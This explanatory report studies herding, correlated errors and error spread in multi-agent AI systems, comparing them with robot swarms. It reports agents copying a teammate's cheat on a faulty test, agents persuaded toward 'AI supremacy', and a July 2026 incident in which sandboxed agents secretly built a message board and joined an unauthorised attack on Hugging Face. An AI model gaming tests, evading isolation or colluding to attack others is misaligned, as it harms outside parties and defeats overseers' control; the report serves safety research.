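| Prisoner's dilemma | Built alike, or an agreement | The same game without messages |
| Pricing by public board | Copying that pays | Hidden prices, or unequal wholesale costs |
| Hidden profile | Undecided between shared evidence and deference | Votes before the discussion, and a record of who mentioned which fact |

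The story titles are the clearest case of agents making the same choice without copying each other. Agents in separate runs had no contact, so a title that recurs across runs must come from the model, the prompt or both. The branch names probably have the same origin, since the agents started together and had little time to see what others had done.

Timing helps show whether agents in the prisoner's dilemma are copying each other. An agent that defects because it saw another agent defect will do so at least one round later. If agents defect in the same round, this suggests that they drew the same conclusion from the same position, unless they had arranged it in their messages.

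The job queue's collapse can also be explained without agents copying one another. An agent that polls more often has a better chance of getting its own job through, whatever the others do, but the queue collapses when they all poll more often. People can ruin a shared resource in the same way, but a group of copies of one model is less likely to include some that hold back. Rejections may also have prompted the agents to poll faster, in which case they were reacting to one another through the congestion.

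When the sellers had a private channel, they made an explicit agreement, which is collusion rather than herding. Matching a price on the public board is closer to copying, and it can be profitable, because a seller gains little by undercutting rivals that will immediately match the new price. But sellers with the same model and the same costs might also arrive at the same price without looking at the board.

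The hidden-profile task looks most like an information cascade, since the group votes against evidence that its own members hold, but these agents could have stated their facts, whereas members of a true cascade see only each other's answers. The group may also have been wrong before anyone spoke, because the shared facts alone would lead four isolated agents to the worse option. Anthropic notes that in research on human groups, members either never volunteer the facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed. Either could explain the Claude groups' results. Making agents trust a lone dissenter more would help here, but would leave them more exposed to a member that lies, which Anthropic tested separately.

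### Experiments that isolate copying

The design of Music Lab, an experiment with people published in 2006, can help show whether agents make the same choices because they copy each other or because they are alike. Participants chose from the same 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets, and in some markets they could see how often others had downloaded each song. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For every model, one population of 1,440 agents chose without seeing others' choices. Another 16 populations of 720 agents each saw a running count of recommendations, and half of these populations also saw the songs sorted by popularity.

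With counts, populations of the same model produced different hits, which would not have happened if the agents' likeness alone explained their choices. Populations without counts were very consistent when Hashemi and colleagues split them into random halves. The first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to isolated agents did, in 12 of 13 models with unsorted lists and in all 13 with sorted lists.

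In 15 of the 16 human markets, popularity had moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half. Among the language models, it moved closer in some cases and further away in others, and the average change was near zero when the lists were sorted. The comparison is rough, because people listened to music and chose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and always tried four. Some of the copying may have been reasonable, since a high count is some evidence that a song is good.

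Measuring copying in a debate requires another control, because an agent that changes its answer after seeing other answers might have changed it anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five GPT-4o agents. Where the agents disagreed, each answered again after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing those answers with the reasoning. Agents changed 37% of their answers after reconsidering alone. When they kept an answer after reconsidering, they switched to another agent's answer 29% of the time once they could see it. Counting every change after exposure as conformity would have given a rate of 47%.

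Of the 960 switches that Hao and colleagues attributed to conformity, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Sharing full reasoning used 57% more text than reconsidering alone, but majority-vote accuracy across all the questions was 77.35% with both methods. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that self-correction in isolation did better than unguided debate among ten copies of one model.

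In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated the effect of a common prompt from the effect of copying. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and told them not to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, when there was nothing yet to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

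Copying had a larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a further experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore explains part of the effect, and the rest may come from the working example, which shows agents how to pass a test they cannot pass honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

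Better models may not herd less. Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in models that reason before answering and in those with higher general test scores. But *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models assessing applications in sequence agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20%. The large models may have reached the same judgement separately, so agreement alone does not establish a cascade. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) also reports that the newer ChatGPT 5.6-sol strictly followed the majority.

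Following others can be useful. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied over 10,000 communities of agents and found that communication made them more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, which had no correct answer, the groups often shifted to the political right. Copying seems safest when agents can easily recognise a good argument.

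### How many independent opinions a group holds

A unanimous vote by 45 agents sounds like strong evidence, but how strong it is depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose that n agents make errors with the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The error of their average judgement then has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. For m independent agents it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

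n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The n opinions count in full when r is 0 and as a single opinion when r is 1. With 45 agents and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 45/14.2, or about 3.2. Another 45 agents would raise it by less than 0.1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number can never exceed 1/r, here about 3.3, however many agents join. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already derived such limits for any sources whose errors are related, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

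In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one.

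Kohli calls this herding, but the judges never saw one another's answers. The correlation comes from the models' similarities and from features of the items that mislead them all. Contact between agents can impose a similar limit. In the theoretical model in Liu, Zhang and Xiong's *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents with narrow attention start to herd, and the effective number then stays bounded even as the population grows.

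### Breaking the symmetry

Identical robots can have the same problem as the agents in the job queue. If 30 robots run the same program and detect the same free charging point, all 30 may drive to it. Designers can prevent this by adding randomness. If each robot sets off with a probability of 1 in 30, exactly one will go about 37% of the time, whereas with a fixed rule either all go or none do. Designers can also give robots different thresholds, so that one leaves to collect food when the nest's store falls to 90% and another only at 80%. The first may refill the store before the second needs to leave. Designers can also mix types of robot, with different programs or equipment for different jobs.

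All three methods stop members from getting in each other's way, and they should work for agents that collide in this sense. Ordinary software can assign each agent a branch name, a starting time or a random delay before it retries the queue. The random number should come from outside the model, because a model trying to choose at random still favors some options. If a model picks a certain branch name 60% of the time, 30 independent copies will on average produce 18 branches with that name, matching the number Anthropic found.

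Identical agents in contact with each other can also become less alike as their experiences differ. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Independent agents assigned to fixed parts of the code had found only 12 of these.

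Shared mistakes are harder to remove. Agents that start at different times will still give the same wrong answer if they all misread the question the same way. Similarly, robots with different thresholds would not detect a fault in a sensor that they all carry.

Changing the prompt seems to have little effect on errors of judgement. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers or raised the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, the nine judges were still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit from giving agents different personas. This raised the accuracy of debates among eight agents from 75.4% to 85.7% on a set of school mathematics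 problems. But eight agents with the same persona that voted without debating scored 90.5%, so much of the gain only recovered accuracy that had been lost by debating.

Randomness and differences between agents have a clearer effect on copying. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano build share portfolios over several rounds of discussion. At low temperatures, they converged on American shares within a round or two. Higher temperatures weakened this convergence. In a further test, groups with mixed temperatures showed less bias and earned better returns than groups with a single temperature. Combining GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek in one group also weakened biased agreement. As Okawa varied a built-in preference, groups of three identical models ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 on a scale where −1 and 1 both mean unanimity.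 Mixed groups ranged from −0.5 to 0.2.

Okawa's explanation uses a formula similar to the one for the majority force in the previous section. Each model's response to the majority follows a steep curve, and averaging curves with different slopes and biases gives a gentler one. The gentler curve makes a small initial lead less likely to grow into full agreement. Kohli's judges had no contact with each other, so there was no such growth that a higher temperature could prevent.

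Studies differ on how much independence a second model family adds. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, to check product data, and measured an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, a very large panel would be worth at most 1.9 independent judges if all its members came from one family, and at most 2.9 if each came from a different family. The 21 judges together were worth about 2.6 independent ones, though they did better than any single judge.

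Kohli found an even smaller benefit from mixing developers. Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77 across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

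A group can vote for a wrong answer even when one of its members has the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Yang and colleagues are more optimistic and report that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Their agents ran on small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which may make more varied mistakes than stronger models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, mixing models will become less effective as they improve.

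Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends that a model monitoring other agents come from a different model family, because one event can make many copies of the same model misbehave together. This advice is sensible, but the measured correlations suggest that such a monitor will still share many of the agents' blind spots.

Mixing models may help more when they differ in what they are willing to do. In Vaid's experiments, one cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent had posted a warning about the faulty test. A team that included a model like Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the test every time, might get such a warning without anyone planning it. Developers would have to find out which model gives these warnings in their own setting. Vaid notes that another study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates'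 cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

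## One faulty member: broken robots and wrong answers that spread

Combining different models is meant to protect a group from mistakes all its members share, but a group can also fail because of a single faulty member. Swarm engineers used to assume that a swarm would tolerate faulty robots well, since no single robot is essential. Experiments showed that the outcome depends on the fault, and that a robot that has failed completely can do far less harm than one that still partly works.

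### Reaching a beacon as a group

In *Safety in Numbers* (2005), Winfield and Nembrini analysed a swarm that moves to a beacon and surrounds it, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield later tested a similar swarm of ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots.

Each e-puck senses only whether the beacon's infrared light reaches it, so it cannot tell where the beacon is. Robots in front block the light for those behind. Each robot turns away from neighbours that come too close, and a robot in the light does so at a slightly greater distance than a robot in the shade. The robots at the front therefore keep edging away from those behind them, towards the beacon. If a robot goes 2.5 seconds without avoiding another robot, it turns towards the centre of the group, which it estimates from its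 neighbours' flashing infrared signals. This keeps the swarm together as it drifts towards the beacon, at about 12 cm a minute for ten robots.

Engineers call this movement swarm taxis. It is emergent in a strict sense, because a small group can't produce it. In *Swarm Tolerance to Failure*, Winfield (2008) put the minimum at about five robots.

### Six ways for a robot to fail

Winfield and Nembrini used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method. They listed the faults that a robot could have and worked out how each would affect the swarm if a few robots had it, which they took to mean fewer than 5%. Their robots stayed together by radio instead of infrared light. The results for a swarm on its way to the beacon were as follows:

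| What fails | What the robot then does | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Stays where it is but keeps signalling | Serious: it anchors the others |
| Radio | Wanders off | Minor: one more moving obstacle |
| Collision sensors | May hit things, though other robots avoid it | Little or none |
| Beacon sensor | Moves with the rest | Too small to notice |
| Control software | Drives away or, at worst, stays put and keeps signalling | Serious in the worst case |
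| Everything | Stands still and sends nothing | None: one more fixed obstacle |

Winfield and Nembrini considered five group behaviours, from staying together to surrounding the beacon, which gave 30 combinations of fault and behaviour. Fifteen had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. In all six serious cases, a robot stays in one place while the others still count it as a member.

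The rule that holds the swarm together also causes the anchoring. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. If too few are, it is programmed to treat this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm, and it turns round. A robot with dead motors and a working radio still takes part in this exchange, so when the others start to move off, they lose its signal and turn back. A robot without power sends no signal and the others go round it, which makes total failure of a robot the least serious kind for the swarm.

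### What happened with real robots

Bjerknes and Winfield disabled one or two of their ten e-pucks and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them. They ran each case ten times.

| Failed robots | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One without power | 387 seconds |
| Two without power | 453 seconds |
| One with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
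| Two with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A robot without power delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is within the normal variation between runs. A robot that had lost only its motors delayed it by about nine minutes. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs, and in the other six up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

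Winfield had earlier said that a single trial, in which the swarm pulled away from two robots with dead motors, demonstrated very high fault tolerance. Six successes out of ten are respectable when a fifth of the robots fail in the worst way, but a swarm that stalls in the other four is too unreliable to deploy.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

If any one robot could do the job alone, a swarm would fail only when every robot had failed, and each extra robot would make that less likely. But swarm taxis needs several robots. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore used a k-out-of-n model, in which a system of N parts works as long as at least k of them do:

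P = Σ C(N, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N

Here q is the chance that a robot is still working after time t, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. The formula for q is e^(−t/M), where M is the average time before a robot fails. Bjerknes and Winfield set M to eight hours, a figure from two years of failure records for 13 robots of other makes. With N = 10 and k = 5, the formula gives a reliability of 99.5% after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 minutes and 29% after eight hours.

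This version ignores anchoring. To include it, Bjerknes and Winfield raised k to 90% of the swarm, because ten robots always got away from one with dead motors but often failed to get away from two. They also set t to the time a swarm needs to get clear of a failed robot, so the model now gives the chance that enough robots keep working for that long.

The time grows with the swarm. A swarm's width is proportional to √N, and its speed falls in proportion to 1/√N. On average, it has to travel half its own width to leave a failed robot behind. If the width is a√N and the speed is b/√N, the time is:

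t = (a√N / 2) ÷ (b/√N) = (a/2b)N

The measured 879 seconds for ten robots give 87.9 seconds per robot. Putting these values into the formula produces the following results:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Share expected to fail in that time | Chance that at least 90% keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 3% | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6% | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 11% | 51% |
| 100 | 147 minutes | 26% | Under 0.1% |

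More dependable robots make a swarm much more reliable. If the average time before a robot fails rises from eight hours to 24, a swarm of 70 is about as reliable as a swarm of 20 was before.

The decline in the table comes entirely from larger swarms taking longer to get clear. If 100 robots could get clear in 15 minutes, as ten robots do, their reliability would be above 99.9%, because the share of robots that fail varies less in a large group. The exact figures deserve little weight because they extend results for ten robots to 100 and treat every fault as a motor failure. But the argument requires only that larger swarms have more failures per hour and don't recover from them any faster.

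Winfield and Nembrini had reached a similar conclusion with a cruder model. Let p₁ be the chance that a robot has lost only its motors and p₆ the chance that it has failed completely. If one anchored robot is enough to stop the swarm, its reliability is:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

The first term, the chance that no robot has lost only its motors, shrinks as robots are added. The second, the chance that every robot is dead, soon becomes negligible. With p₁ at 0.1% and p₆ at 10%, the best size is three or four robots, which is too few for swarm taxis. Winfield and Nembrini warned against taking this result literally, and the later experiments showed that one anchored robot does not stop a swarm of ten.

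Growth is dangerous when the number of faulty members a group can tolerate does not grow with it. As an invented example, suppose that each robot has a 10% chance of a partial failure, and that three simultaneous partial failures stall a group of any size. The risk of a stall is 7% with 10 robots and 89% with 50. If a stall instead requires partial failures in 30% of the group, which means three robots out of 10 or 15 out of 50, the risk is still 7% with 10 robots but less than 1 in 10,000 with 50. A group of agents that all rely on the same document may be unable to tolerate even one faulty member.

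### A member that is wrong but persuasive

A robot without power most closely resembles a crashed agent. The agent writes nothing, so the software running the team can notice the missing reply and start another agent. A robot with dead motors is closest to an agent that gets its part of the task wrong but keeps writing fluent messages that other agents use.

Winfield and Nembrini found control failures the hardest to analyse, but expected them to do little harm because their robots' control program had only three behaviours. An AI agent's control program is a language model, and nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong. A failure analysis of an agent team therefore has to start from the effects a faulty agent would have on the other members.

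Anthropic tested how well an agent copes with an unreliable source. The agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were simple scripts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision, and the agent's instructions did not mention that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

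As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. Anthropic also calculated the results of a simple rule for ignoring a scout once its reports have clearly contradicted those of two others. Ordinary software could apply such a rule wherever reports overlap.

General distrust would be a poor remedy, because agents would then do even worse on the hidden-profile task. Anthropic points out that people balance trust and suspicion through institutions such as reputation and courts, which treat sources differently. A record of each agent's past accuracy would similarly let agents trust an unreliable source less without distrusting everyone who disagrees with the majority.

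Many agent teams do not check their members' work even this much. The best-known catalogue of their failures, the MAST taxonomy (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), lists 14 kinds in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents and inadequate checking of results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to teams that had to settle on a probability. In one team, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority view disappeared.

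The taxonomy covers teams whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents that act for different people and hold private information can also fail in ways that MAST does not list. They avoid some of the failures it does list, such as losing the history of a shared conversation.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions on subjects from medicine to programming. The main problems were that agents did not recover from a mistake or made the group decision badly. Isolated mistakes in the first round mattered less, and many problems appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Because the collection includes no successful discussions, it cannot show how often discussion corrects a mistake. The findings do suggest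 that a team's first answers are worth keeping so that a correct one can be recovered later.

### Team structure and checking

Some team structures limit the damage from a faulty member better than others. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares three structures. In a linear team, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents discuss the work as equals. In a hierarchical team, a senior agent judges the work of the others, who may also talk among themselves. Huang and colleagues tested two existing systems of each kind, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, by planting subtle mistakes in one agent's work without telling the others.

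Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 5.5% in hierarchical ones. It fell most in programming, by 22.6%, because a small error can make a whole program fail. In translation it fell by only 4.7%.

The ranking may depend as much on which agent was faulty as on the structure. In both linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code and the last agent in line tested it. In one of the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so the judge always had a second answer to compare. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchical teams to such comparisons. They never made the judge faulty, and there was no agent above the judge to catch its mistakes.

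The researchers also tested two remedies. One encouraged every agent to challenge the messages it received, and the other added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the two systems that had lost the most performance, the remedies together recovered up to 96.4% of the loss.

A more capable faulty agent did more harm. When Huang and colleagues instructed an agent to make subtle mistakes, performance fell by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o. The weaker model tended to lose track of the instruction when teammates asked for corrections. Newer models follow instructions better still. But this result concerns deliberate mistakes, and a better model probably makes fewer unintended ones.

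Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied ordinary mistakes in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, with the same computing budget for each. Their most striking result is a measure called error amplification, which is 1 for a single agent:

| Structure | Error amplification | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
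| Independent agents, with their outputs simply joined together | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Agents debating as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Agents under a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator plus some direct contact | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The independent agents had no contact with each other, so the 17.2 figure cannot reflect mistakes spreading through the team. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the text that the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. When they counted failed tasks instead, they put the increase at 1.1 to 1.3 times, and the average success rates imply almost no increase for the teams that communicated. Amplification did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of the teams.

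In their count of factual errors, teams whose work was checked by a coordinator or through debate made 22.7% fewer errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Both studies suggest that a team's structure matters mainly because it determines who checks whose work.

A coordinator is an obvious weak point, although the available evidence is mildly reassuring. In a web-browsing test, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. But a coordinator that confidently gives every worker the same false premise could do much more harm than a weak one, which may just divide up the work badly.

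### When one error becomes many

A faulty agent can do more than lower the quality of a single result, because agents that accept its error may pass it on. Whether the error spreads depends on a simple product:

R = readers × chance of adoption × chance that no check catches it

R is the average number of agents that adopt an error from each agent with the error. Suppose ten agents read each message, each reader has a 30% chance of adopting an error in it, and checks miss half of these errors. Then R = 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5. One wrong agent leads to an average of 1.5 more, those lead to 2.25 more, and after five steps about 21 agents are wrong. If better checks miss only 20% of the errors, R falls to 0.6, and the error dies out after reaching an average of 2.5 agents, including the first.

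These numbers are invented, but adoption rates can be high. Vaid measured a 94% rate for copying an accepted cheat. At that rate, with no checks, just two readers per agent give an R of 1.9.

R is an average, so an error can die out by chance even when R is above 1. Growth also slows once most agents have the error. In a group that runs on a single model, an adoption rate of 30% might mean that each reader decides independently, or that all readers adopt the same three errors in ten and reject the other seven. R is 1.5 in both cases, but in the second, most errors die out immediately and a few reach the whole group. A checker that runs on the same model may well miss those few.

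Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied the spread of ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to promote a cause. Some causes were harmless, such as whale welfare, and others harmful, such as AI supremacy over people. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as a convert only if, at the end, its own notes clearly argued for the cause.

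Some agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model were persuaded to support AI supremacy, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 were. Harmless causes spread more easily. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents turned from their assigned work to software for translating whale sounds. When the first agent with the idea could contact only one other, the idea had to pass through that agent to reach the rest, and far fewer adopted it.

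In a second experiment, agents met in pairs, and the software wiped their conversations after each meeting, so an idea could last only in the files they kept. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, an idea tends to spread if each agent that has it meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that the agent passes it on in one meeting. If p is 25%, for example, each agent with the idea would need to meet more than four others.

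A short warning in the agents' instructions about self-spreading ideas protected them almost completely, even after Papadopoulos and colleagues had tried to adapt the messages to get past it. A warned agent often persuaded the other agent to remove the idea from its files. Agents with work to do passed ideas on less often, mainly because the work distracted them. Agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious of what they read. In a small imitation of Moltbook, ideas did not spread through posts alone, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence of very successful spread on the real site.

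They conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. Anderson agrees that it is currently easy to mitigate, but suggests that the ideas most likely to arise and spread in real groups may be hard to reproduce in a test. The warning also covers only ideas that promote their own spread. Agents copy an honest mistake in a shared file because it looks like useful information, so the warning would probably not stop them.

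### Leaving the fault behind

A swarm recovers from a broken robot by moving away from it. The broken robot affects others only while they can detect its signal, and it doesn't change their programs. A healthy robot that gets stuck beside it still has working motors. Because the fault is never passed on, R for a motor failure is zero, and the danger comes from how long the swarm takes to escape.

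Agents cannot escape an error in this way. If an agent writes a wrong figure in a shared file, any agent with access to the file can still read it weeks later, after the first agent has finished. Copying the file also copies the error exactly. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) notes that in the July 2026 incident, an early agent shared a wrong account of how the task was evaluated, and its successors accepted it.

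Agents do not always copy exactly, though. In the paired meetings, they often restated an idea in their own words, and it changed as it spread. A message about the rights of AI systems lost the part about rights and kept only the practice of treating the next agent as real. A message about American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. The altered ideas could spread as well as the originals.

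A stored message also has no effect until an agent reads it and acts on it. Agents that had saved an idea only in an ordinary file passed it on 17% of the time. In most of the failures, the agent never mentioned the idea to the next agent.

Permanent records make errors easier to repair in one respect, because software can find and replace every exact copy of a wrong figure. Access logs may also show which agents have read it. Paraphrases are harder to find, and decisions based on the error are harder still. If an agent has already used the wrong figure to choose a design, correcting the figure does not change the design.

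Both robot studies propose a kind of immune response, in which healthy robots recognise a partly failed neighbour and isolate it. The fault is hard to detect when that neighbour still signals normally. Isolation would be enough for robots, because one robot's motor failure has no lasting effect on the others. An overseer who isolates a faulty AI agent also has to withdraw what it wrote and recheck the work that relied on it.

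## The July 2026 incident: isolated OpenAI agents that formed a group

An overseer can also try to keep agents apart from the start, so that errors cannot spread between them. OpenAI tried this in a security test in July 2026, but about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation.

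### Two reports and their limits

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published the technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside researchers whom OpenAI had allowed to study the agents' records, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report before publication.

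The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read date from 7 July or later. They could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

Their evidence was the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and chain of thought. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The analyst agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to point out that an agent's action was plainly malicious. The researchers did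 not catch any analyst agent lying, but they doubt they would have noticed.

The message counts are therefore firmer than the findings about the agents' motives. The counts come from fairly simple text searches, and the researchers could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. The findings about motives rely on AI classifications that the researchers had little time to inspect. The collection includes very few agents that never found the messages, so it cannot show why most agents in the test stayed out.

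### From a note to a message board

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. Some had budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network.

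Agents that used the store left traces that other agents could see. In May, during training, an agent left a note there asking others to upload a missing file it needed. By the next day, agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI wiped the store in early July while dealing with an outage, then restarted its security tests.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the data that the flaw produced. The agent had noticed that other agents were using the same store and that it could create folders there. It used a folder name to ask for ideas, and other agents soon found the folder and replied with folders of their own.

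This is stigmergy in the strict sense. The first message was addressed to nobody in particular, and its author could not know whether anyone would read it. It stayed there until other agents found it while looking for something else. About five hours earlier, agents had started a separate board in another part of the store, which the founder of the main board did not know about. Agents had done much the same in May, so these models evidently came up with the idea easily.

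| Time (UTC) | The main board |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | First message |
| Three hours later | 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages |
| Six hours after the first message | 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 July | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials; OpenAI's next batches of agents begin to arrive |
| 11 July, afternoon | Most messages concern the attack |
| 13 July | About 1,200 agents have taken part, with over 70,000 messages and files |

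The board gained 53 agents in its first three hours but only 23 in the next three. Much of the later growth came from new agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Even at the end, only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents had joined.

Unlike an ant's trail, these messages did not fade, and by the evening of 9 July the list of folder names had grown to 14 megabytes. Agents began to look for ways to avoid reading all of it. One created a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody posted there. About five hours later, another agent set up a mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. The next morning, an agent saw another's mailbox and deliberately copied the idea, because its own list of messages would be shorter than the full one. The agents' similarity to each other and copying therefore both contributed to this convention. The researchers counted about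 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July.

### HOLD, VETO and STOP

The agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. An agent used HOLD to ask others to leave alone something it was working on, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call for an activity to end. A file could also have a named owner, the only agent that was supposed to change it.

In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy, but wondered whether breaking the ownership rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

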